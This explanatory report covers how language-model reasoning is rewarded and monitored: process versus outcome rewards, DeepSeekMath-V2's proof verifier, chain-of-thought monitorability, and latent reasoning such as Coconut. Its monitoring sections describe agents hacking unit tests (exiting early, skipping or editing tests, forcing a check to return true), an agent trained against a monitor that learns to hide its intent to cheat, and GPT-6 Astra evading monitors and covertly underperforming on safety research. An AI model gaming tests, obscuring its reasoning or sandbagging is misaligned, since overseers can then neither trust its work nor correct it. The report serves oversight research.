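Jia and colleagues proved in general that a solver that maximises progress, measured with any model, also maximises the true reward. They also proved that rewarding the chance of success, as many developers had been doing to train language models, can fail badly. In a task they constructed, the best strategy under that reward earns at least a third less than the maximum true reward.

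Their main theorem shows that a learner can recover step rewards from recorded totals, but it applies less directly to language models. It requires good coverage of the individual steps, and it also assumes that one fixed strategy produced all the recorded attempts and that the true step rewards are among those the learner considers.

The proof also depends on different attempts passing through the same positions. A learner might overrate an early step and underrate a later one so that the errors cancel in the total. If many attempts reach and leave the same position by different routes, some will include only one of the errors, which will then show up in their totals. Robots and board games often return to the same position. In a language model, the position is usually all the text so far, so two attempts that differ in their first word never share a later position.

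Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO, which trains language models on preferences between responses. If each token counts as a step, covering the steps means covering whole texts, and the exponential saving disappears. The theorem also concerns recorded data, whereas R1's training generated new attempts as the model changed, a case Jia and colleagues left to future work. Their result removes one argument for paying people to grade steps, but it does not establish that checking answers would work as well for training a language model.

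### A small model rewarded for matching human steps

*DeepSeekMath* and *Rewarding Progress* appeared before R1. In July 2026, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* compared rewards using a step reward that did not come from sampled answers. Three researchers at New York University trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on grade-school problems from GSM8K. They used GRPO with five attempts per problem and varied only the reward.

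Their program extracted the calculations from the human-written solution to each problem. A step in the model's solution counted as correct if it matched one of these calculations, and the process reward was the share of correct steps. Solutions more than one and a half times as long as the human one received a penalty. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Three more runs combined the two rewards.

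| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 problems (per cent) | Logically valid solutions, 45 problems (per cent) | Deviation from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.13 | 56 | 3.00 |
| Steps only | 63.73 | 22 | 6.49 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10 | 60 | 3.49 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40 | not reported | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30 | not reported | not reported |
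| Answer only | 53.75 | 40 | 3.64 |

Rewarding only the steps, known as process supervision, gave accuracy ten percentage points higher than rewarding only the answers. The paper's abstract also describes the step-rewarded solutions as more valid and closer to the human reference length, but the detailed results contradict this. Only 22 per cent of those solutions were logically valid, compared with 40 per cent for the model rewarded for answers, and their lengths were further from the reference. A model that judged the errors often found contradictions in the step-rewarded solutions.

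The reward helps to explain this, because it checked each calculation separately, so a solution could collect correct calculations without connecting them into an argument. The reward still partly reflected the final answer, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces it. Giving a tenth of the reward to the final answer seems to have made the solutions coherent again, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

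These differences are tentative because the researchers ran each condition once, and 22 and 40 per cent of 45 problems are only 10 and 18 solutions. The reward also requires a human solution to every training problem, and it penalises a model for using a different valid method.

The solvers in these experiments had at most nine billion parameters. Small models probably gain the most from step rewards, because these rewards can still separate promising attempts from hopeless ones when every attempt at a hard problem fails. A model as large as R1-Zero finds right answers more often, so step rewards might help it less.

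### Problems that ask for a proof

In these experiments, a program could check the answer, so developers could choose whether to reward steps. Many mathematical problems have no answer to check. When the task is to prove a statement, the statement is given at the start and the solution consists entirely of the argument.

In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues showed in *Proof or Bluff?* that scores based only on final answers are a poor guide to how well models write proofs. They gave 11 of the best reasoning models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs, and had human graders mark the results. Such models were already doing very well on AIME, where only the final number counts, but the researchers concluded that they had substantial limitations in writing rigorous proofs.

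Scores rose quickly. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a paper on grading proofs, cites the announcement. In November, DeepSeek published a model that also reached gold-medal level. The company explained in detail how it had rewarded rigour.

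### Training a verifier for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weakness that Petrov and colleagues had found. It reports that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and also accepted others with obvious flaws. A developer who wants to reward rigour therefore needs a better grader first.

The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians gave a sample of these proofs one of three scores:

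- **1:** the proof is complete and rigorous, with every step clearly justified.
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or missing details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or gap.

A model called the verifier then learned to read a proof, list its problems and give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, if its report followed the required format. If an expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier earned 0.5.

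This reward had a loophole much like the one in answer checking. A verifier could give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that did not exist. To close it, the researchers added a second grader, the meta-verifier, trained on expert judgments to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a report with invented faults received little reward even if its score was right. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier also produced those quality figures, so the verifier was being measured by the standard it was trained to meet.

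As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find and expert labelling became slower. The researchers automated the labelling by having the verifier examine each new proof many times. The meta-verifier then checked every report of a fault, and a report counted as confirmed if most of these checks agreed with it. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or 1 if no report was confirmed. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

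The verifier reads each proof repeatedly to catch faults that a single reading misses. This works for faults it detects occasionally, but a proof whose only fault is one it can never detect gets a perfect label however many times it is read. OpenAI's prover-verifier game included a "sneaky" prover that searched for such faults, whereas DeepSeek's verifier was trained only on the failures of a prover trained to write correct proofs.

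### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

The proof writer, or generator, started from the verifier's weights and at first earned the verifier's score as its reward. One problem remained. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment:

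R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the mark for the quality of the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing.

With m = 1, a perfect proof earns a reward of 1 if the generator rates it as perfect. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and 0 if it rates it as perfect. A proof with minor errors earns 0.62 if the generator rates it accurately and 0.50 if it rates it as perfect. When a proof is more likely to be worthless than perfect, the generator earns more on average by rating it as worthless, but it earns the most by finding and fixing the fault before it finishes.

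The verifier gives one score to the whole proof, which avoids the difficulty DeepSeek had earlier in deciding where one step ends and the next begins. This is still process supervision, because the score depends on whether the argument holds. Proofs also lose points for missing details, so the rubric rewards some of what makes a proof easy to follow.

The formula covers the finished proof and the self-assessment, but not any working done beforehand. This resembles Kirchner and colleagues' suggestion to separate solving from explaining, so the requirement should reduce accuracy less here than in OpenAI's experiment. But Shao and colleagues report no run without the self-assessment reward, so its effect on proof quality is unknown.

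### Competition results and their price

DeepSeek tested the final model, DeepSeekMath-V2, on recent competitions, and mathematicians marked its best proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8 |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3 |

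DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant had scored 90. On the basic half of *IMO-ProofBench*, a set of 60 proof problems from Google DeepMind, it did better than the Gemini system that had reached gold-medal standard, and on the harder half it was competitive with that system. It still failed to solve the most difficult olympiad problems.

These scores depended on a great deal of computing, while the human contestants had a few hours to work on the problems. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times. It then selected the 64 best and rewrote each one eight times, each time in response to a different report from those examinations. This produced 512 new proofs per round for up to 16 rounds, or about 8,200 rewritten proofs for a single problem. The process stopped early if a proof passed all 64 examinations.

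Part of that computing went into making the proofs checkable. An answer-only system can stop once it has a number, while this one kept examining its proofs until it found no more faults. But the examinations also made the model more capable. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, the quality of its proofs rose with more rounds of self-criticism, up to eight attempts in a row. When it chose the proof it rated best from 32 lines of work, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. DeepSeek's verifier did the scoring in that test, so a proof with an undetected fault would have counted as a success.

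The same caution applies to DeepSeek's comparison with other companies' models. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition, its model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when each wrote proofs without revising them. The verifier that had supplied the reward for training DeepSeek's model again graded the proofs. The competition results are stronger evidence because people graded them, though DeepSeek recruited the graders itself.

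It is hard to say how much capability is lost by requiring written proofs to be checkable. A proof that nobody can check does not complete the task, so making it checkable is part of the capability. The same is not true of problems where an unexplained answer would be just as useful to the customer.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also provides little evidence about weaker readers. Its verifier was as large as its generator, and in the final tests a single model did both jobs. Mathematicians marked its proofs. DeepSeek did not test whether a small model or a layperson could find the errors, which was the question in OpenAI's experiment.

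### Proofs that a machine can check

A program can grade proofs with near certainty if the model writes them in a formal language. Lean, the best-known such system, requires every step to follow from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and a small core program checks that it does. A model trained on the results of Lean's checks cannot earn reward with a persuasive but faulty argument, which removes much of DeepSeek's worry about learned graders. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) cites two automated provers from 2025, Seed-Prover and Aristotle. Aristotle's developers describe it as working at IMO level.

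A proof that Lean accepts may still be hard for people to read. It can call an automatic search with a single command, and the checker accepts the result even though the text doesn't show why the claim is true. If the author writes out every inference instead, the proof may be too long for anyone to follow. Turning a proof written for people into a separate version that a machine can check takes extra work. *DeepSeekMath* tested a model on this task, using informal mathematics as the starting point and requiring a proof that Isabelle, a program similar to Lean, would accept.

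Lean's check is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it does not help anyone understand the argument or learn how the model found it. People also have to compare the formal statement with the question they meant to ask, because Lean will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

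## Leaving the chain of thought unsupervised: the monitorability tax

DeepSeek based DeepSeekMath-V2's reward on its finished proofs and its assessments of them, not on any earlier reasoning. Some developers deliberately exclude the reasoning from the reward so that they can read it for signs of cheating or harmful intentions. OpenAI has tried to do this since its first reasoning model. Its researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for two drawbacks of keeping reasoning informative. The developer gives up the improvement that training on the reasoning text would bring, and needs extra computing to run a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

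### Why OpenAI does not reward the reasoning

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) gives the main argument for leaving the chain of thought unsupervised. He argues that a model rewarded only for its results has no direct incentive to hide a bad idea in its reasoning, so a developer can read that reasoning to monitor whatever ability the model gains from it. The argument doesn't cover harmful tendencies that need no written reasoning, since those may never appear in the text.

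In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues gave a reason to expect readable reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Language models first learn from human writing, so the reasoning that helps them most is probably in human language too, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it. For example, a model repairing code might write that the job looks hard and it might skip a few tests. Writing this makes the model more likely to skip them, so the stated intention is part of how it arrives at the act, and a monitor can read it.

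When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from training pressure and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it. Text that users see has to comply with usage policies, but a model may recall details about a dangerous chemical before refusing a request. Training the model to leave out such details could also teach it to leave out its intentions. Baker and colleagues suggest that a separate model could summarize the reasoning for users, so that the original can stay as it is.

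Leaving the chain of thought unsupervised is the reverse of process supervision, which OpenAI had recommended in 2023 as both safer and more capable. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of text. The steps in a written solution to a mathematics problem are the work itself, so a grader can mark a false calculation wrong whatever the model intended. An agent that edits code does its work through its actions, and its chain of thought only describes what it is considering. A grader may therefore approve of the chain of thought while the actions are bad.

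### What a monitor found in the reasoning

Baker and colleagues tested how much the unsupervised chain of thought revealed while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time. The model had to write code that passed a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether other code works. It found two general ways to cheat. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them.

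The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for cheating. It caught 60 per cent of these two cheats when it saw only the agent's actions and final outputs, and 95 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought. About 23 per cent of its alarms appeared to be false when it could read the reasoning, compared with 19 per cent when it could not. These false-alarm rates are rough because the researchers counted any alarm about a different kind of cheating as false.

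The monitor also found cheats that worked only on particular problems. In one published case, the model wrote that a real solution would be hard and considered making a verification function always return "true". Monitoring helped with capability as well as safety, because the researchers used its alerts to fix training tasks that would otherwise have rewarded cheating.

### Training against the monitor

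If a monitor can recognise an intention to cheat, a developer might penalise the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. To test the effect, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent to make failing tests pass. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the tests but failed once the researchers undid the agent's changes to them.

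One agent was rewarded for passing tests. It soon learned to edit them, and it cheated more and more as training went on. It wrote openly about the cheating in its chain of thought, and by halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case.

A second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests without setting off that monitor. Throughout training, it solved more tasks honestly than the first agent and cheated less. It still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor's detection rate fell almost to zero because the agent's reasoning now looked like ordinary work on the problem and no longer revealed its plans to cheat.

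The second agent looks like the better product on these figures, with more honest solutions and fewer dishonest ones. The objection to deploying it is that its remaining cheats would be very hard to find. The researchers could count them only because they designed the tasks around a form of cheating that a program could detect.

They also tried using the monitor to screen solutions from two agents, one trained against it and one whose reasoning had been left alone. Each agent wrote solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor found more honest solutions than the other and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the dishonest share of its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the other agent's stayed low.

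Midway through training, the agent with unsupervised reasoning often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts, so filtering would leave the developer with no usable answer on those tasks. By Leike's way of counting, making 32 attempts instead of one is a compute tax of 3,100 per cent. That agent had learned to cheat very often, so the tax would be much smaller for a developer who repaired the tasks first.

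### The improvement a developer gives up

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a monitorability tax by not applying strong pressure to the chain of thought. In their experiment, the tax is the extra honest solutions that the second agent found. They published the results only as curves, and the gain came from one set of coding tasks, so the experiment doesn't provide a general estimate of the tax.

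A developer could avoid most of this tax if it could tell when the reasoning stopped being informative, because it could train against the monitor until then and keep the improvement. Telling when to stop requires a measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the monitor, and a developer with such a measure could penalise cheating directly. The tax is therefore hardest to avoid on tasks where nobody can reliably measure cheating.

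The experiment probably makes monitoring look more fragile than it is in practice. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, and cheating this crude would be obvious to a monitor that also saw the agent's actions. A complicated deception may be hard to carry out without reasoning about it in writing. Baker and colleagues expected this protection to weaken as models became able to do more without written reasoning.

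They count training against a monitor as a form of process supervision and suggest that developers might apply such supervision to only part of the chain of thought. The risk also depends on what the grader scores. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 counted words in the target language, so it did not reward the model for leaving out an intention, whereas a grader that penalizes bad intentions does.

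Even a developer that never grades the reasoning puts some pressure on it. Baker and colleagues fixed the training tasks in which their monitor had caught cheating, so any cheating it missed could still earn rewards. Penalizing long reasoning makes a model cheaper to run, but could lead it to do more of its reasoning in activations. Training on final answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe OpenAI's aim as avoiding "strong" direct pressure on chains of thought, a looser rule than applying none.

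### Giving monitorability a score

To find out whether reasoning is becoming less informative, developers need a way to measure it. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a set of 13 evaluations in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. They scored each one by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag.

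Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 200 responses. The monitor flags 32 of those 40, a rate of 0.8, and clears 144 of the 160 honest responses, a rate of 0.9. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 80 per cent of the responses but would score 0 because it caught no cheating. One that flagged responses by coin toss would score about 0.25.

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its own work, describes three types of test. In some, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect that the change influenced the answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, which experts have listed, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. The rest concern a property of the output that the researchers can establish separately, such as whether the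 model cheated.

Most of the leading models that OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. But monitorability was very low in one test, which checked whether models reveal in their reasoning that they are agreeing with a user to please them. Two months earlier, Emmons and colleagues had also found high monitorability in several frontier models, though they scored legibility and coverage instead. They warned that their method measured how models reason by default and could not replace tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

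Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, because a monitor had more text to examine. A developer can therefore improve monitorability by using more compute to generate longer reasoning.

A developer can also ask a model for more text after it has answered. OpenAI's researchers asked four of the company's models follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had meaningfully affected the answer, while the earlier reasoning was still in the model's context. This made monitoring more accurate, especially when the original reasoning had been short. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, and a monitor that saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question improved less. The results are preliminary, but the method lets a developer generate extra text only when a response needs closer inspection.

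### Two training runs

OpenAI's researchers also measured monitorability during two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. On this evidence, rewarding outcomes at the scale used in 2025 did not make reasoning materially harder to monitor. The researchers pointed out that they had only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

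One test did seem to show a decline late in training. It used a hint to induce sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) and checked whether the monitor could detect this in the reasoning. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues traced the decline to noise. For each question, they had compared 30 responses with the hint and 30 without, and had kept every question on which the hint seemed to have any effect. A hint with no real effect will seem to have one by chance about half the time, and the monitor's score then drops because it fails to detect an effect that doesn't exist.

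The corrected method uses some of the responses to decide whether the hint had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this change, too few questions were left from about step 600 to report a score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitorability held steady, because by then the model seldom sandbagged on these questions.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

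The other meaning of the monitorability tax comes from an experiment on model size. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning in activations and less in text. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same math, science and programming problems, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort.

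The researchers compared the models at equal capability, measured as the average score on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and a set of programming-contest problems. In general, a developer could deploy a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would need more computation to answer each question.

In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and solves a type of problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 15,000 tokens to do equally well, for a total of 15,000 units. In Leike's terms, the extra 5,000 units are a compute tax of 50 per cent. The small model gives the monitor fifteen times as much text to check, and less of the reasoning is likely to be hidden.

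OpenAI also expresses this tax as a loss of capability. A developer who spends 15,000 units could have the large model write 1,500 tokens, and it would probably score slightly higher than the small model does for the same money. OpenAI describes the loss as small and the gain in monitorability as large. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter a lot to a customer if the small model has to write many more tokens.

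The result has other weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the rest, possibly by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training problems. A larger model might have a greater advantage on unfamiliar work, which would make the tax higher than the experiment suggests.

A developer accepts both versions of the tax to keep a monitor informed, but at different times. When it creates the model, it gives up the improvement it would have gained from training on the reasoning. Longer reasoning takes extra compute with every answer. Someone who deploys a small model with unsupervised reasoning incurs both.

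### Early gains that depend on the training data

If monitorability rises during ordinary training for right answers, the tax is negative for at least part of that training. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined how widely this holds. They started with two small open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that already wrote long chains of thought. They trained copies of each on different kinds of problem for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and correct format, and tracked g-mean² throughout. Most of the tests added hints to questions.

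| Training problems | Best gain in g-mean², steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures are averages over the two models and some of the tests. Most of the gain came early, as in OpenAI's runs, but its size depended on the kind of training problem. Instruction-following problems, which require a response to satisfy stated constraints, helped most at first, while a mixture of all kinds held up best later. The early column uses the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, so chance makes its figures look somewhat better than typical performance.

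More capable models were not reliably easier to monitor. Average capability rose with most kinds of training, but its correlation with monitorability varied by model and subject. In mathematics, the correlation was positive for the smaller model and negative for the larger. Training only on instruction-following problems substantially reduced the smaller model's capability, which is a drawback for a developer who chooses those problems to improve monitorability.

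Adding the instruction-following problems last worked better. Xiong and colleagues trained the models for 600 steps on everything else, then for 600 steps on instruction-following. The larger model's peak score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 when it never trained on such problems. The smaller model's peak rose from 0.420 to 0.566. Part of the gain may be due to the additional training, since the other models had only 800 steps.

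One experiment by Xiong and colleagues shows a small trade-off between accuracy and monitorability. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a response limit of 8,192 tokens, it performed slightly better than with a limit of 4,096, but its average g-mean² was 0.29 instead of 0.36. OpenAI had found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Both results can be right, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the response limit during training. They suggest that a tight limit may lead a model to write more concisely and informatively.

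It is less certain that their scores measure what a monitor needs. The more monitorable versions of the models attended more to the prompt, both when reasoning and when answering, and their answers often attended less to the reasoning. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model could score well by repeating them, even if its answer didn't depend on its reasoning. The researchers checked this by altering the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

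### GPT-6 Astra and the decline of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and reports lower scores at most output lengths. Monitorability is linked to reasoning length, as discussed earlier, but if Astra is harder to monitor than Sol when both write the same amount, shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the decrease.

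Astra also has far more control over what it writes while reasoning. When OpenAI asked models to alter their chains of thought in specified ways, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time in chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model with this much control could keep its chain of thought uninformative if it had a reason to.

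Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests that instruct Astra to evade its monitors, which don't show whether it would do so unprompted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that it can probably evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

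Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra doing poor work on safety research, in most cases without an obvious decision to do so in its chain of thought. One of them thought the model might be uneasy about the tasks and said there was no evidence of a strategy. The monitors did not flag the poor work in most of these sessions. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, according to the OpenAI system card discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

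### What the decline does to the 2025 estimates

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons, and each affects estimates of the monitorability tax differently.

Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, so it has become less clear which text to leave unsupervised. When a model reasoned in a separate block and then answered, a developer could leave that block alone and still train the answer freely. If an agent communicates as it reasons, a strict rule against supervising its reasoning would also exclude from training some of the text that affects other people. The developer would then give up a larger improvement than the one forgone in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

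Pachocki also writes that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. This reduces the benefit of leaving the chain of thought unsupervised. Baker and colleagues recommended giving up some improvement because their unsupervised agent openly described its cheating in its chain of thought. If a model can control its reasoning without being trained against a monitor, its developer may give up the same improvement and learn less from the text.

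The remaining reason is that better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning. This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier experiment on model size, in which larger models were harder to monitor at the same capability. As the best models do more of their reasoning in their activations, a developer who wants an easily monitored substitute may have to choose a model further behind them and let it reason for longer. The extra compute and the loss of capability would both grow. At some point, extra reasoning might not close the gap at all, and the 2025 experiment does not show where that point is.

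The finding that monitorability held up during two reinforcement learning runs concerned changes within a run, so Astra's decline doesn't refute it. Astra and Sol differ in several ways, and comparing them can't show which difference caused the decline. One difference is Astra's use of recurrent depth, which, according to Fortune (2026), leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. Still, the decline makes the reassuring 2025 results a poor basis for estimating how much capability would be lost by keeping a model of Astra's class monitorable.

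Pachocki thinks the problems may be solvable. He hopes OpenAI can learn how its training objectives interact and can combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's activations. In the meantime, the company has extended monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute.

He also expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. If he is right, hard-to-monitor reasoning will also limit capability, because developers will have to delay or restrict models they cannot oversee. OpenAI has already done this on a small scale. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its safeguards until the work complied. Those safeguards include monitoring all tool use and alerting people who can stop a task.

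## Reasoning in activations instead of text: from Coconut to GPT-6 Astra

A monitor can learn from a chain of thought only if the model does its reasoning there. Some architectures let a model do more of its reasoning in activations. They either pass a vector from one step to the next, where an ordinary model would pass a word, or use recurrent depth, which runs the same layers repeatedly. If these designs make models more capable or cheaper to run, a developer who keeps all long reasoning in text gives up that gain. Researchers have measured the gain in small models, but OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-6 Astra, the first frontier model reported to use such a design.

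### Why a transformer needs written steps

A Transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the number at around 100 in current frontier models. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits the model's serial depth, the longest run of dependent steps it can complete before it outputs a token.

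If a model has 100 layers and a problem needs 1,000 layers' worth of dependent steps, the model can't finish in one pass. But it can write down an intermediate result as a token, which enters at the bottom layer on the next pass, and the calculation continues for another 100 layers. The model needs at least ten passes, with nine written tokens between them, and usually far more of both, because an intermediate result seldom fits in one token.

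The content of a model's reasoning text matters as well as its length. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which models produced rows of dots before answering. The dots let the models do more calculations in parallel, which helped on problems that split into independent parts. But a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer or increase the number of calculations the model can do in sequence.

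A model that reasons in text also does about as much computation to produce "therefore" as to choose the step on which the whole solution depends. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which people's language areas stay mostly inactive during reasoning tasks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because language models learn nearly everything they can do from text.

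### The bandwidth argument

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. In it, automated researchers at a fictional company add a "higher-bandwidth thought process", called neuralese recurrence, to their model's chain of thought in March 2027. It passes information from the model's late layers back to its early ones as a vector instead of text, so people can't read it. *AI 2027* presents this as a step towards AI systems that escape human monitoring.

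A model's activations can hold far more information than the tokens it writes. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so choosing one token conveys at most 16 bits. The vector that passes between the model's layers has 5,280 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it can hold 84,480 bits, or 5,280 times as much as the token.

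The 84,480 bits are the channel's capacity, and most of them may make no difference, because many different vectors can lead to the same next step. A chain of thought of 5,000 tokens can hold 80,000 bits, and the model can attend to any of those tokens. A model that reasons in text also passes information between tokens through its activations, since each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Only the text, however, can carry information from a late layer back to an early one. Choosing a definite word can also help, because it discards small errors that a vector might carry forward.

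How much a model gains from the wider channel is therefore a question for experiment.

### Coconut: passing on a vector instead of a word

Hao and colleagues at Meta tested the idea in December 2024 with a system called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model turns its final activation vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks a word and uses that word as its next input. In latent mode, which special markers switch on and off, Coconut instead uses the vector itself as the next input.

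The model learns to use these vectors by starting from written solutions. It first learns to write out every step. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. Training adjusts the vectors only to make the rest of the solution easier to predict, so they don't have to reproduce the missing text.

The researchers built every version from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and tested them on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles. They designed one of the puzzle sets, ProsQA, to require planning. Each ProsQA puzzle lists statements that link invented categories, such as "grimpus" and "rorpus", and the model has to find the links that lead to the right category among many that lead to dead ends.

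| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K accuracy (per cent) | Tokens or vectors, GSM8K | ProsQA accuracy (per cent) | Tokens or vectors, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 25.0 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 2.2 | 76.7 | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 8.2 | 97.0 | 14.2 |
| Coconut's training stages, no vectors | 21.6 | 2.3 | 95.5 | 8.2 |
| Coconut's training stages, blank tokens in place of vectors | 24.1 | 2.2 | 96.6 | 8.2 |
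| Vectors, but no gradual stages | 14.4 | 8.2 | 76.1 | 14.2 |

Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA by 19.5 percentage points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the model searching several paths at once. In one puzzle, they made the model continue in words after its first vector, and it gave the most likely next category a probability of only 0.33. After the second vector, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. A model reasoning in words would have had to choose a path at the first step, and the written-reasoning version often chose a wrong one and then made up a link to get off it.

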